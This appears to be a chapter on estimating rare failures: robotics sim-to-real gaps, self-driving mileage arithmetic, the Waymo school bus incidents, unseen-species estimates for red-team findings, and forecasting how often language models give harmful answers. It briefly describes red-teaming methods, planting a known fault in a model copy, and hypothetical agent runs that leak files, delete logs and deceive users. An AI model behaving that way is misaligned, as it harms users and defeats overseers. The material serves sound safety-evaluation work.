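The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a system trained or tested in simulation is used in the real world. Every simulator simplifies the world, so it may get friction slightly wrong or leave out the delay between a command and the motor's response. Learning by trial and error widens the gap, because the system picks up any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

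One remedy is to randomly vary the friction, weights, delays and lighting in each simulated run instead of trying to find their exact values. A controller that works under all these variations has a good chance of working in reality, provided the real values fall within or near the simulated range.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how OpenAI trained a humanlike robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. The training took place entirely in simulation, with the physics and other conditions varied at random. The score was the number of positions the hand reached in a row, up to 50, before it dropped the block or got stuck. The median score was 50 in simulation. On the real hand it was 13 after training with all the random variation, 2 when the researchers left the physics fixed, and 0 when they varied nothing.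 The variation made the controller work on the real hand, though far less well than in simulation. Training with it took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three years without it.

Engineers can also tune the simulator to real data. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) recorded a few minutes of data from the motors of a four-legged robot, which were hard to describe with equations. They trained a small neural network to predict the force each motor would produce and put that network into the simulator. The robot then learned in simulation to walk, run and get up after a fall. The recordings did not need to cover every kind of fall, because the same motors drive ordinary and rare movements. A small amount of easily collected data about one component can therefore improve the simulation of unrecorded events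 that involve it.

The third remedy mixes real examples with simulated ones. In *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) trained robot arms to pick up unfamiliar objects. Adding simulated grasps reduced the number of real ones needed for a given performance by a factor of up to 50. The team also trained a network to make simulated images look like photographs. Arms trained with that network and unlabelled real images did about as well as arms trained on 939,777 labelled real grasps. The method mainly reduced the need for labels and robot time, and the researchers still needed real images to know what the simulation should look like.

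### How many miles a safety claim needs

Testing a self-driving car on real roads runs into the arithmetic of rarity. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the fleet needs

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

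without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. If a fleet records k deaths, chance alone shifts the count by about √k, so the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the count. A 20% margin therefore requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Bounding the rate of a more common harm takes far fewer miles. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first calculation gives 3.9 million miles.

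Today's fleets drive far more than the one Kalra and Paddock imagined. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a document from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take just over two and a half years. But Waymo changes its software many times in that time, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and the next month the company released the software it later blamed for its cars passing stopped school buses.

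### Concentrating on the dangerous moments

A simulator can drive billions of miles, but if its traffic is realistic, nearly all of them are as uneventful as real ones. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore made the surrounding cars behave dangerously much more often than real drivers do, then corrected the result for the difference.

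The correction is called importance sampling. Let x be everything the other road users do in one run, p(x) its probability in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the more dangerous simulation. C(x) is 1 if the car under test crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate in normal traffic is then

P(crash) = Σ p(x) × C(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The second sum is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × C(x) over runs of the dangerous simulation. To estimate it, the tester adds up the weights, p(x) / q(x), of the runs that crashed and divides by the total number of runs. The exaggerated probabilities cancel out, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in normal traffic. This holds for any q that gives some chance to every crash that can happen under p.

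Suppose another car swerves into the lane once in 100,000 normal runs, and half of these swerves cause a crash (both figures are invented). The true crash rate is 5 in a million. The tester makes the other car swerve in one run out of ten. In 1,000 runs, the tester should expect 100 swerves and 50 crashes, and each crash gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 5 in a million, which matches the true rate. Seeing 50 crashes in normal simulated traffic would have taken ten million runs.

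The method is harder to apply to a long drive. If the simulator changes the probabilities at 200 moments, the weight is a product of 200 ratios, and a few runs with very large weights can determine the result. The estimate is still unbiased, but it varies so much between tests that it is useless. Feng and colleagues changed the other cars' behaviour only at critical moments, which leaves the ratio at 1 everywhere else. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous and what it should do. They cut the uneventful moments from the driving records used for training, because the informative moments were too few to have much influence otherwise. This is another case in which removing common examples helped a network learn from rare ones.

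A real automated car drove on highway and city test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. This method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer miles than ordinary testing. If the same factors applied to the 275 million miles above, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

The estimate is unbiased only for the traffic model that supplies p. If real drivers swerve three times as often as the model assumes, the estimate in the example is a third of what it should be, and extra runs only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. A situation missing from the simulator has no runs to reweight. The result also depends on C. If C counts only crashes, a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone gets a perfect score.

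### Hazards from generative models

Writing rare situations into a simulator by hand is slow, so developers have turned to world models. These are neural networks that learn from recorded drives to predict how a scene will continue, given the car's actions. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reviews this research and describes rare events and hostile manoeuvres as sparse and expensive to validate in closed loop, that is, in tests where the car's actions change what happens next. Some of the methods it lists are meant to address this shortage. One steers a generator towards dangerous traffic while trying to keep it physically plausible, and another uses text descriptions to generate images for chosen subgroups of driving conditions.

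World models have a sim-to-real gap of their own. Each predicted moment builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate. Zeng and Dong count long-horizon drift and hallucination among the field's failures. They also note that better-looking output doesn't necessarily make closed-loop driving safer. A generated video of a near-collision can look convincing even though the other car brakes harder than any real car could. A self-driving system trained on such scenes may learn to brake for dangers that don't exist.

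A filter meant to remove implausible scenes will favour familiar hazards if it judges plausibility by similarity to recorded drives. The developer may end up with thousands of scenes in which a car cuts in from the left and none in which a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Counting the generated scenes wouldn't reveal this gap, just as counting successful attacks doesn't reveal how many kinds of attack a red team has found.

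Generated scenes are also hard to reweight to match real traffic. The tester needs to know how often each scene would occur on real roads, but the generator provides at most the probability that it would generate that scene. World models can therefore produce training examples and reveal failures, but estimating how often those failures would occur on real roads requires a separate model of real traffic.

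### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no one at the wheel approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along the bus's entire left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Given the miles the fleet was covering, the agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

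The school district in Austin, Texas, had also been recording violations. On 24 November 2025, Topka, the head of the regulator's defects office, referred to 19 documented incidents there in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

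Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and repaired all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

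On this account, the cars were stopping or had stopped for the bus, and a change elsewhere in the software made them move again. More recordings of school buses might not have prevented that. If Waymo had run school bus tests on every new release, it might have caught the problem, provided the tests lasted long enough for the car to start moving again. Any shortage may have been in testing rather than training.

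Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the repair, so the recall did not change how they drove. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The district disagreed, and in a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet it counted five violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout had only begun that day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. But according to The Washington Times (2025), Austin officials pointed to at least three incidents after the rollout ended.

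A photograph in Ekbatani (2026), *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, shows Waymo testing its software on the district's own buses in December. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company and the district had worked together to collect data on various light patterns and conditions, and that Waymo's performance had materially improved. Returning to the place where the system failed and recording the same buses is the most direct way for a developer to fill a gap in coverage.

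The violations continued, and Ekbatani reported that the district had confirmed 24 by 20 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, published a preliminary account of one of them, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no one was hit.

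Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB also began looking into a 25 March incident, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, Claims Journal reported. NHTSA had identified a large number of reported incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said it had finished the repair. The query will assess whether the repair was adequate and look for the causes of the later incidents.

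### How to read the regulator's count

The regulator's statement that most incidents happened after the repair does not show whether the repair reduced their rate, because the period after the repair was much longer. Only eight weeks passed between the first incident that Waymo attributes to the fault and the end of the rollout, while the following year contained perhaps 35 school weeks. If the cars met equally many buses each week, a hypothetical 10 incidents before the repair and 11 after it would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about three quarters, while 10 before and 90 after would mean that it had doubled.

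Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the regulator's summary marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Calculating an incident rate would also require the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging if true, but citations are an incomplete measure, because a violation leads to one only if someone records it, often with a camera on the bus, and the police act on it. Several of those months also fell in the summer holidays.

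The later incidents may have several causes. On 12 January the car stopped and asked for help, and a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. More training examples of school buses could make the car ask less often, but the direct remedies would be better training for the assistants or a rule that the car stays stopped when a bus might be loading. It is unclear how many other incidents began this way. Senator Markey's office asked seven operators of self-driving vehicles, including Waymo, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

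Part of the August fault may also have remained after the repair. Or the cars may have trouble with particular lights, angles or road layouts that are rare in their training data, which would be a true case of missing examples. Waymo plausibly considered this, given the decision to record light patterns on the district's buses. The company could test this explanation by replaying recorded encounters through two versions of the software, one trained with the new recordings and one without, while keeping the remote assistants' answers the same.

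The failure in this case persisted after a targeted repair and targeted data collection, but the case does not show that a scarcity of examples caused it. Human drivers also passed the same bus on 12 January, so the case does not show that Waymo's cars did worse than people would have.

In late November 2026, a few weeks after the regulator opened its query, Waymo recalled its cars again for other uncommon situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls affected all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Moving off too early after stopping resembles the school bus fault, but that doesn't establish a common cause.

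### From roads to language models

A simulated car and a real one obey the same laws of motion. An engineer who measures a car's braking on a dry road can calculate how it would brake for a child, even if no child ever ran in front of it. No comparable law connects the text a language model writes with the text users write. A developer who simulates a conversation with someone in the third week of a psychotic episode can't use ordinary conversations, or anything else it has measured, to calculate what that person would type.

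Physics covers only part of driving, so the contrast is less sharp than it seems. A simulator has to learn behaviour and convention from data, including other drivers' choices, the meaning of a flashing light and a police officer's gestures. According to Waymo, the school bus fault arose in the part of the system that handles behaviour, in a prediction about what the bus driver intended to do.

Engineers can reproduce the software an AI agent uses almost exactly, since a copy of a mail server can run the same code as the real one. The people who write the mail are much harder to reproduce. Reflection AI's experiments with its misuse probe, described earlier, fit this pattern. Replacing working tools with imitated ones barely lowered the probe's score, while training only on conversations from a synthetic campaign lowered it a lot. A lab with a limited budget may therefore do better to simulate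 the tools and spend the savings on real conversations.

Developers can borrow random variation from robotics by varying the language, tone, length and setting of their synthetic examples, as researchers did when training probes for high-stakes conversations. Robotics engineers can also measure real friction and check that it lies within the range they varied, but a developer who varies the tone of an invented crisis can make a similar check only with records of real crises.

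Language models also face more deliberate attacks than self-driving cars do. Other drivers rarely study a car's weaknesses, so how often they swerve helps an engineer estimate the danger. But someone who wants a model's help with a crime can search for the one phrasing that works and use it every time. A p(x) that was realistic for last month's requests may therefore be a poor guide to next month's.

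Importance sampling has the same problem with simulated conversations as with generated road scenes. The weight depends on the probability that a real user would write a given text, and nobody knows that probability. A language model can calculate its own probability of writing the text, but using that number as p gives the failure rate for an imaginary population of users who write like the model. Simulated deployments of language models, described in a later section, start from real conversations to try to get closer to real use.

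Reweighting works well when a lab samples from its own traffic, because the lab sets the sampling rates and so knows them exactly. Suppose a filter marks some conversations as suspicious, and reviewers read one in ten of these and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each failure they find counts ten times if it was among the suspicious conversations and 10,000 times if it was among the rest. If the reviewers judge correctly, the total is an unbiased estimate of the failures in that traffic, even when the filter is poor. A poor filter makes the estimate noisier, because it leaves more failures among the rest, where each one found adds 10,000 to the total. Reweighting can't account for situations that no user has brought to the system yet.

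## How much of the tail has a lab never sampled?

A lab that sorts its recorded failures into kinds can estimate how many kinds it has yet to see and how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind. Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem. Ecologists who survey insects in a rain forest never catch every species, so they estimate how many they missed from the number they caught only once or twice. The lab can do the same with the kinds of failure it has recorded only once or twice.

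### The chance that the next failure is new

The oldest of these estimates comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Suppose a lab has recorded n failures, and f1 kinds of failure appear exactly once among them. Someone picks one of the n failures at random and sets it aside. The other n − 1 failures contain nothing of its kind only if that kind appeared once, and the chance of this is f1/n. If failures arrive independently from a source that doesn't change, the failure set aside is no different from the next one to arrive. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore

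P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ f1 / n

The algebra gives the same answer. Let p_s be the probability that a failure is of kind s. That kind is absent from n failures with probability (1 − p_s)^n, so the expected total probability M of all unseen kinds is

E[M] = Σ p_s × (1 − p_s)^n

Kind s appears exactly once with probability n × p_s × (1 − p_s)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

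E[f1] / n = Σ p_s × (1 − p_s)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a result showing that the estimate is, on average, too high by at most 1/n. The estimate requires no guess about how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

Suppose a lab has sorted 1,000 recorded failures into types, and 40 types appear once and 20 appear twice (invented figures). About 40/1,000, or 4%, of further failures would be of new types. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for the typical error, where f2 is the number of types seen exactly twice:

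error ≈ √( [2 × f2/n + (f1/n) × (1 − f1/n)] / n )

Here it comes to about 0.9 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 2% and 6%. A guarantee that holds for every distribution is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives one with a margin of error of 16 points either way at 95% confidence, and narrowing that to one point would take about 260,000 failures.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a search program to find better formulas for each sample. The formulas' mean squared error was about 20% lower than that of f1/n, a modest gain for a lab that mainly wants to know whether the unsampled share is 4% or 40%.

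### How many kinds remain unseen

The 4% could consist of a few fairly common types or thousands of extremely rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed only a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds:

unseen kinds ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

In the example, this is 1,600/40, so at least 40 types remain unseen. If the lab has found 160 types, it has found at most 80% of all types.

The formula can be derived by assuming that every kind is equally common. If each of K kinds appears λ times on average, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are about K × e^(−λ), K × λ × e^(−λ) and K × (λ²/2) × e^(−λ). Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives exactly the first. When some kinds are rarer than others, the formula's estimate is too low, because very rare kinds add a lot to the unseen total but hardly anything to f1 and f2. *Determining Window Sizes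 using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) states that the estimate is unbiased only if all the undetected kinds are equally likely. Otherwise, it is a lower bound on average, though not necessarily in every sample.

Chao's number estimates how many types remain unseen in total, not how many the lab will find next. If the 40 unseen types share the 4% equally, 100 more failures would reveal about four of them. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) illustrates the difference with 15 answers from a language model to the same question. Five more answers would have added about one new meaning on average, and Chao's estimate was higher because it covers all the unseen meanings.

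Both estimates also depend on sorting failures accurately by type. If a classifier mistakenly gives each of ten failures of common types its own label, f1 rises from 40 to 50. The Good–Turing estimate then rises from 4% to 5%, but Chao's bound rises from 40 to about 62.

### How software testers use the estimates

A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it crash. If it finds no crash after a week, engineers need to know how much that proves. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. A crash that no earlier input caused counts as a new species, so the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new crash.

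In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that decodes images. The table shows the counts and an estimate of the total number of paths, calculated using Chao's method.

| Running time | Inputs | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance of a new path per input | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | about 6,370 |
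| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | – | 5,408 |

The Good–Turing estimate correctly indicated that the search had slowed about ninefold between 12 and 24 hours. Engineers had previously looked at the time since the last discovery, which fell from 18 minutes to 31 seconds over the same period and made the search seem to be speeding up.

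Chao's method was less accurate. After 12 hours it estimated that there were at least about 6,370 paths, but after a week the fuzzer had found only 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The estimate at 24 hours was too low. The formula requires samples from a fixed distribution, but AFL's distribution changes as the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them.

In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs to find the point at which fuzzers run out of new code to reach. They found a clear ceiling for only one program. They also tested seven estimators of this ceiling on programs where the true value was unknown, and all seven predicted false peaks that the fuzzers later exceeded. One proposed remedy is to trust an estimate only once the number of code elements seen once equals the number seen twice.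 *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan to test this rule and does not yet include results.

In fuzzing, f1/n can also fail when one input reveals many new kinds at once. If engineers count each piece of code as a species, a single input can discover a thousand. In an invented example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth input enters a new region of the program, and f1/n jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one piece of code seen nowhere else, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth. A lab could do the same with agents by counting a run that leaks a file, deletes a log and deceives a user, each in a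 new way, as one draw with something new in it, not three.

### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a kind once is rarely enough to train on it or measure how a model handles it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore ask how much of real use consists of states with fewer than τ examples:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), added up over all states x with fewer than τ examples

P(x) is the probability of state x in deployment. A state might be an activity such as walking, or walking with the sensor at a certain angle. With τ = 1, B is the total probability of the states the lab has never seen, which Good–Turing estimates. A higher τ also includes states the lab has seen too rarely. Pal and colleagues use B as the share of uncovered cases in the weighted average from the section on crowding out, to separate errors caused by missing data from those caused by a weak model.

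A second version multiplies each state by a weight w(x) for the harm that a mistake would do:

B*(τ) = Σ P(x) × w(x), added up over the same states

The researchers illustrate the measure with data from a wristband that recognises activities, using a threshold of 150 examples and weights they chose themselves. Walking has 307 examples, which is above the threshold, so it adds nothing. Climbing stairs has 134 examples, a share of 8.0% and a weight of 0.6, so it adds 0.048. Falling forward has 122 examples and a smaller share, 7.3%, but it adds more, 0.073, because its weight is 1. By this measure, the next recordings should be of falls.

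Their main result is that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was 94.9% in both the 1,674 short recordings from the wristband and the 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that this kind of blindness is a general property of deployed machine learning.

The 94.9% figure depends almost entirely on how finely the team divided the states. A tester can push the result towards 100% by adding distinctions, or to zero by merging states. With one state per activity, the five activities whose counts the paper lists each have more than 120 recordings, so none would count as a blind spot at a threshold of five. The team got 94.9% by dividing the same recordings by small differences in angle and intensity. If 94.9% of 1,674 recordings lie in states with at most four recordings each, there must be at least 397 such states. In a public dataset of the same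 type, the team's finer definitions raised the number of observed states from 14 to 44 and then to 78.

The hospital result has the same problem. Each state was a detailed diagnosis code, and 261 of the 275 admissions (94.9%) had a code that fewer than five patients shared. Only 14 patients remained, so at most two codes met the five-patient threshold. This is to be expected with so few patients and so many codes, and the match with the wristband data is probably a coincidence. The public activity dataset is also effectively small, because its 1,533 recordings come from two people and overlap by half, which makes them far from independent.

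Training may also transfer between states, for example from walking at one angle to walking at a slightly different one. The right division would separate two situations only when training doesn't transfer between them, and a lab can learn whether it does only from experiments.

The paper presents its method as Good–Turing, but its calculations use raw frequencies, setting P(x) to the state's share of the sample. An unseen state then has a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero, although unseen states were the reason for the method. The proper version is easy to compute. Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all kinds seen exactly k times as (k + 1) × f_(k+1) / n, as Lee and Böhme explain. Adding this up for k from 0 to 4 gives

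B(5) ≈ (f1 + 2 × f2 + 3 × f3 + 4 × f4 + 5 × f5) / n

This is the share of the sample in states with at most five examples, while the raw frequencies give the share in states with at most four. The correction could only raise the 95%, by an amount that depends on how many states have exactly five examples.

No such correction works for the harm-weighted version. A lab can use the counts to estimate the total probability of unseen states, but not how harmful those states are, so it has to assume a weight for situations it can't describe. With raw frequencies, an unseen catastrophe adds nothing to B*, however large its weight.

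### Kinds the source can't produce

All these estimates describe the process that drew the sample. If that process never produces kind s, then p_s is zero and the term for s disappears from both sums in the derivation. Kind s can't appear once or twice, so the counts contain no evidence that it exists.

Suppose a language model writes short English requests, and the lab collects 10,000 on which its system fails. Ten kinds of failure appear once, so the chance that the next one is new is about 0.1%. Suppose also that 5% of failures in real use happen in weeks-long conversations, which the generator never writes, and that the other 95% resemble the generated ones. The chance that the next real failure is of a kind missing from the collection is then

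0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 ≈ 5.1%

This is about fifty times the estimate. Writing more requests would bring the 0.1% even closer to zero and leave the 5% untouched.

Pooling generated failures with recorded ones also hides the gap. If the lab adds 99,000 generated failures of familiar kinds to the 1,000 recorded ones in the earlier example, f1 stays at 40 but n rises to 100,000. The estimate falls from 4% to 0.04%, although the lab has learned nothing about real use. As with test scores, the remedy is to calculate f1/n separately for each source.

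Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs AFL can generate. Liyanage and colleagues count the fuzzer, the code that connects it to the program and its starting inputs as part of this search space, and point out that changing any of them can make new code reachable. An AI lab's search space likewise depends on its environments. If its simulated office has no calendar, no number of runs will reveal a leak through a calendar invitation.

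The 3/n rule also covers only prompts like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This difference is partly intended, because most users never ask for anything harmful. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur, who works at a security company, knows of no large public collection of them.

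Human testers also find only some kinds of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that who is on a red team, what instructions they get and which tools they can use influence which risks the team covers. If nobody on the team speaks Yoruba, a Good–Turing estimate based on the team's finds won't reveal the failures in Yoruba.

### Comparing several sources

A random sample of real use solves most of this problem for situations that users already bring to the system. The sample has to include conversations that no user or monitor has flagged, as in the review scheme at the end of the previous section.

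A modest sample of real failures can show how much a large synthetic set misses. If 60 of 500 real failures are of kinds absent from the synthetic set, the set misses about 12% of real failures, give or take three percentage points. This comparison doesn't require a separate estimate of the missing kinds because they appear in the real sample.

When real samples are scarce, a lab can compare two imperfect sources using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about 30% of the population.

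Suppose human red-teamers find 60 kinds of failure and an automated red-teamer finds 80, with 24 kinds in common (invented figures). The people found 24 of the program's 80 kinds, or 30%, so their 60 kinds should be about 30% of the total:

total ≈ (60 × 80) / 24 = 200

Together they found 116 kinds (60 + 80 − 24), which leaves about 84.

The calculation assumes that a kind of failure found by one source is no more or less likely to be found by the other. But some failures are easy for everyone to find, and both sources may start from the same published attacks. Either would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too small. If these effects account for 12 of the 24 shared kinds, the estimate without them would be 400. If the sources deliberately search different areas, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too large. The estimate also leaves out kinds that neither source can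 produce.

A third source helps check for such problems. If comparing the human and automated red teams' findings gives an estimate of 200 kinds, but comparing the human team's findings with user reports gives 500, the two red teams probably share strengths and blind spots. Zhang and colleagues built a pool of attacks by experts and automated methods for their agent tests, which could supply such a comparison if someone sorted the attacks by kind.

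Expert lists can include situations that no source has ever produced. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red-teamers try to cover the whole range of possible harm and use detailed lists of risks to organise their work. A clinician can list a psychotic episode that develops over six weeks without having a recording of one, and the lab can then see that it has no examples. The list shows known gaps but not how much of real use they make up, and it leaves out whatever the experts didn't think of. The lab can check for such omissions by counting the failures in a real sample that fit none of the entries.

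### Why adversaries break the assumptions

Good–Turing assumes that draws are independent and come from the same source, but attackers learn from each other and from the lab's repairs. If someone posts a working trick on a forum, hundreds of people may copy it. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 failures in the example are copies of one trick. The 4% estimate still describes all failures as long as the copying continues. But the other 400 failures contain the 40 types seen once, so among attackers who don't copy, about 10% of further failures would be of a new type. Once the lab blocks the popular trick, 10% is the better estimate, though it may be too low if the copiers start looking for new tricks.

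The error can be very large for fuzzers that learn from their results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that the chance of discovering a given fault rises as such a fuzzer learns, so estimates that assume purely random inputs are far too low. An engineer who relies on them may stop the search orders of magnitude too early. Lee and Böhme later tested three estimators designed for fuzzers that learn. One was at least 100 times too low on all eight programs, while the other two were too high, typically by a factor of 30 to 70. A lab that studies attackers would prefer an estimate that is too high, but none of the three estimators is accurate enough to settle whether a system is safe.

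*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. For AI systems, attackers' tools improve with each new model, so a reassuring estimate may be out of date within months.

Red-teamers who adapt their attempts also produce fewer independent draws than the number of attempts they record. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the results of the last, has carried out one trial. By that count, five campaigns of 200 attempts each are five draws, too few to usefully estimate what remains unseen. More independent draws would require new testers who don't know what the others found.

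Kaur also recommends trying a search on a model known to have the dangerous capability, to measure how often the search elicits it. The same check works for failures whose examples are expensive to produce. A lab could train a known fault into a copy of its model, such as leaking private details late in a very long conversation, and give the copy to a red team that doesn't know about the fault. If the team never finds it, a low Good–Turing estimate based on the other failures the team found is not evidence about failures of that kind.

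## How often will a rare failure happen after release?

The estimates in the previous section start from failures a lab has already recorded, but a new model has no such record. Its developers may test it on thousands of requests before users send it billions. If the model fails on one request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but the model would fail about 1,000 times a day if users sent it a billion requests daily.

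Researchers have developed two ways to estimate, before release, how often a rare failure will happen afterward. One measures how close the model comes to failing on each test request and extrapolates from the closest cases. The other replays real conversations using the new model and counts its failures.

### The chance of a bad answer

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same request can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Two queries can have different elicitation probabilities even if the model answered both safely in the test.

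Checking only one answer per request can miss many harmful requests that a model will sometimes comply with. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

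If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

The expected number of failures is the sum of each query's probability of producing one, and a few queries with high probabilities often account for most of the total. Suppose 100 of a million queries each have a 1% chance of producing a failure, and the rest each have a one-in-a-billion chance. The 100 queries contribute one expected failure, and all the others together contribute about 0.001. Many small probabilities can also add up to a high risk. Jones and colleagues found cases where the overall risk was high although no single query was likely to produce the failure.

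### Extending a straight line

Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries from a much smaller test. They first turned each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the high end for many distributions:

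ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so

ln(1/n) = aQ + b

−ln n = aQ + b

Q = −(ln n + b) / a

The paper prints the last line as −(ln n − b)/a, which has the wrong sign in front of b and doesn't follow from the line above it.

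An invented example shows how much the sign matters. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For 100,000 queries, ln n ≈ 11.5 and Q ≈ −1.41, which converts to a probability of about 1.7%. The printed formula would instead give more than 99%.

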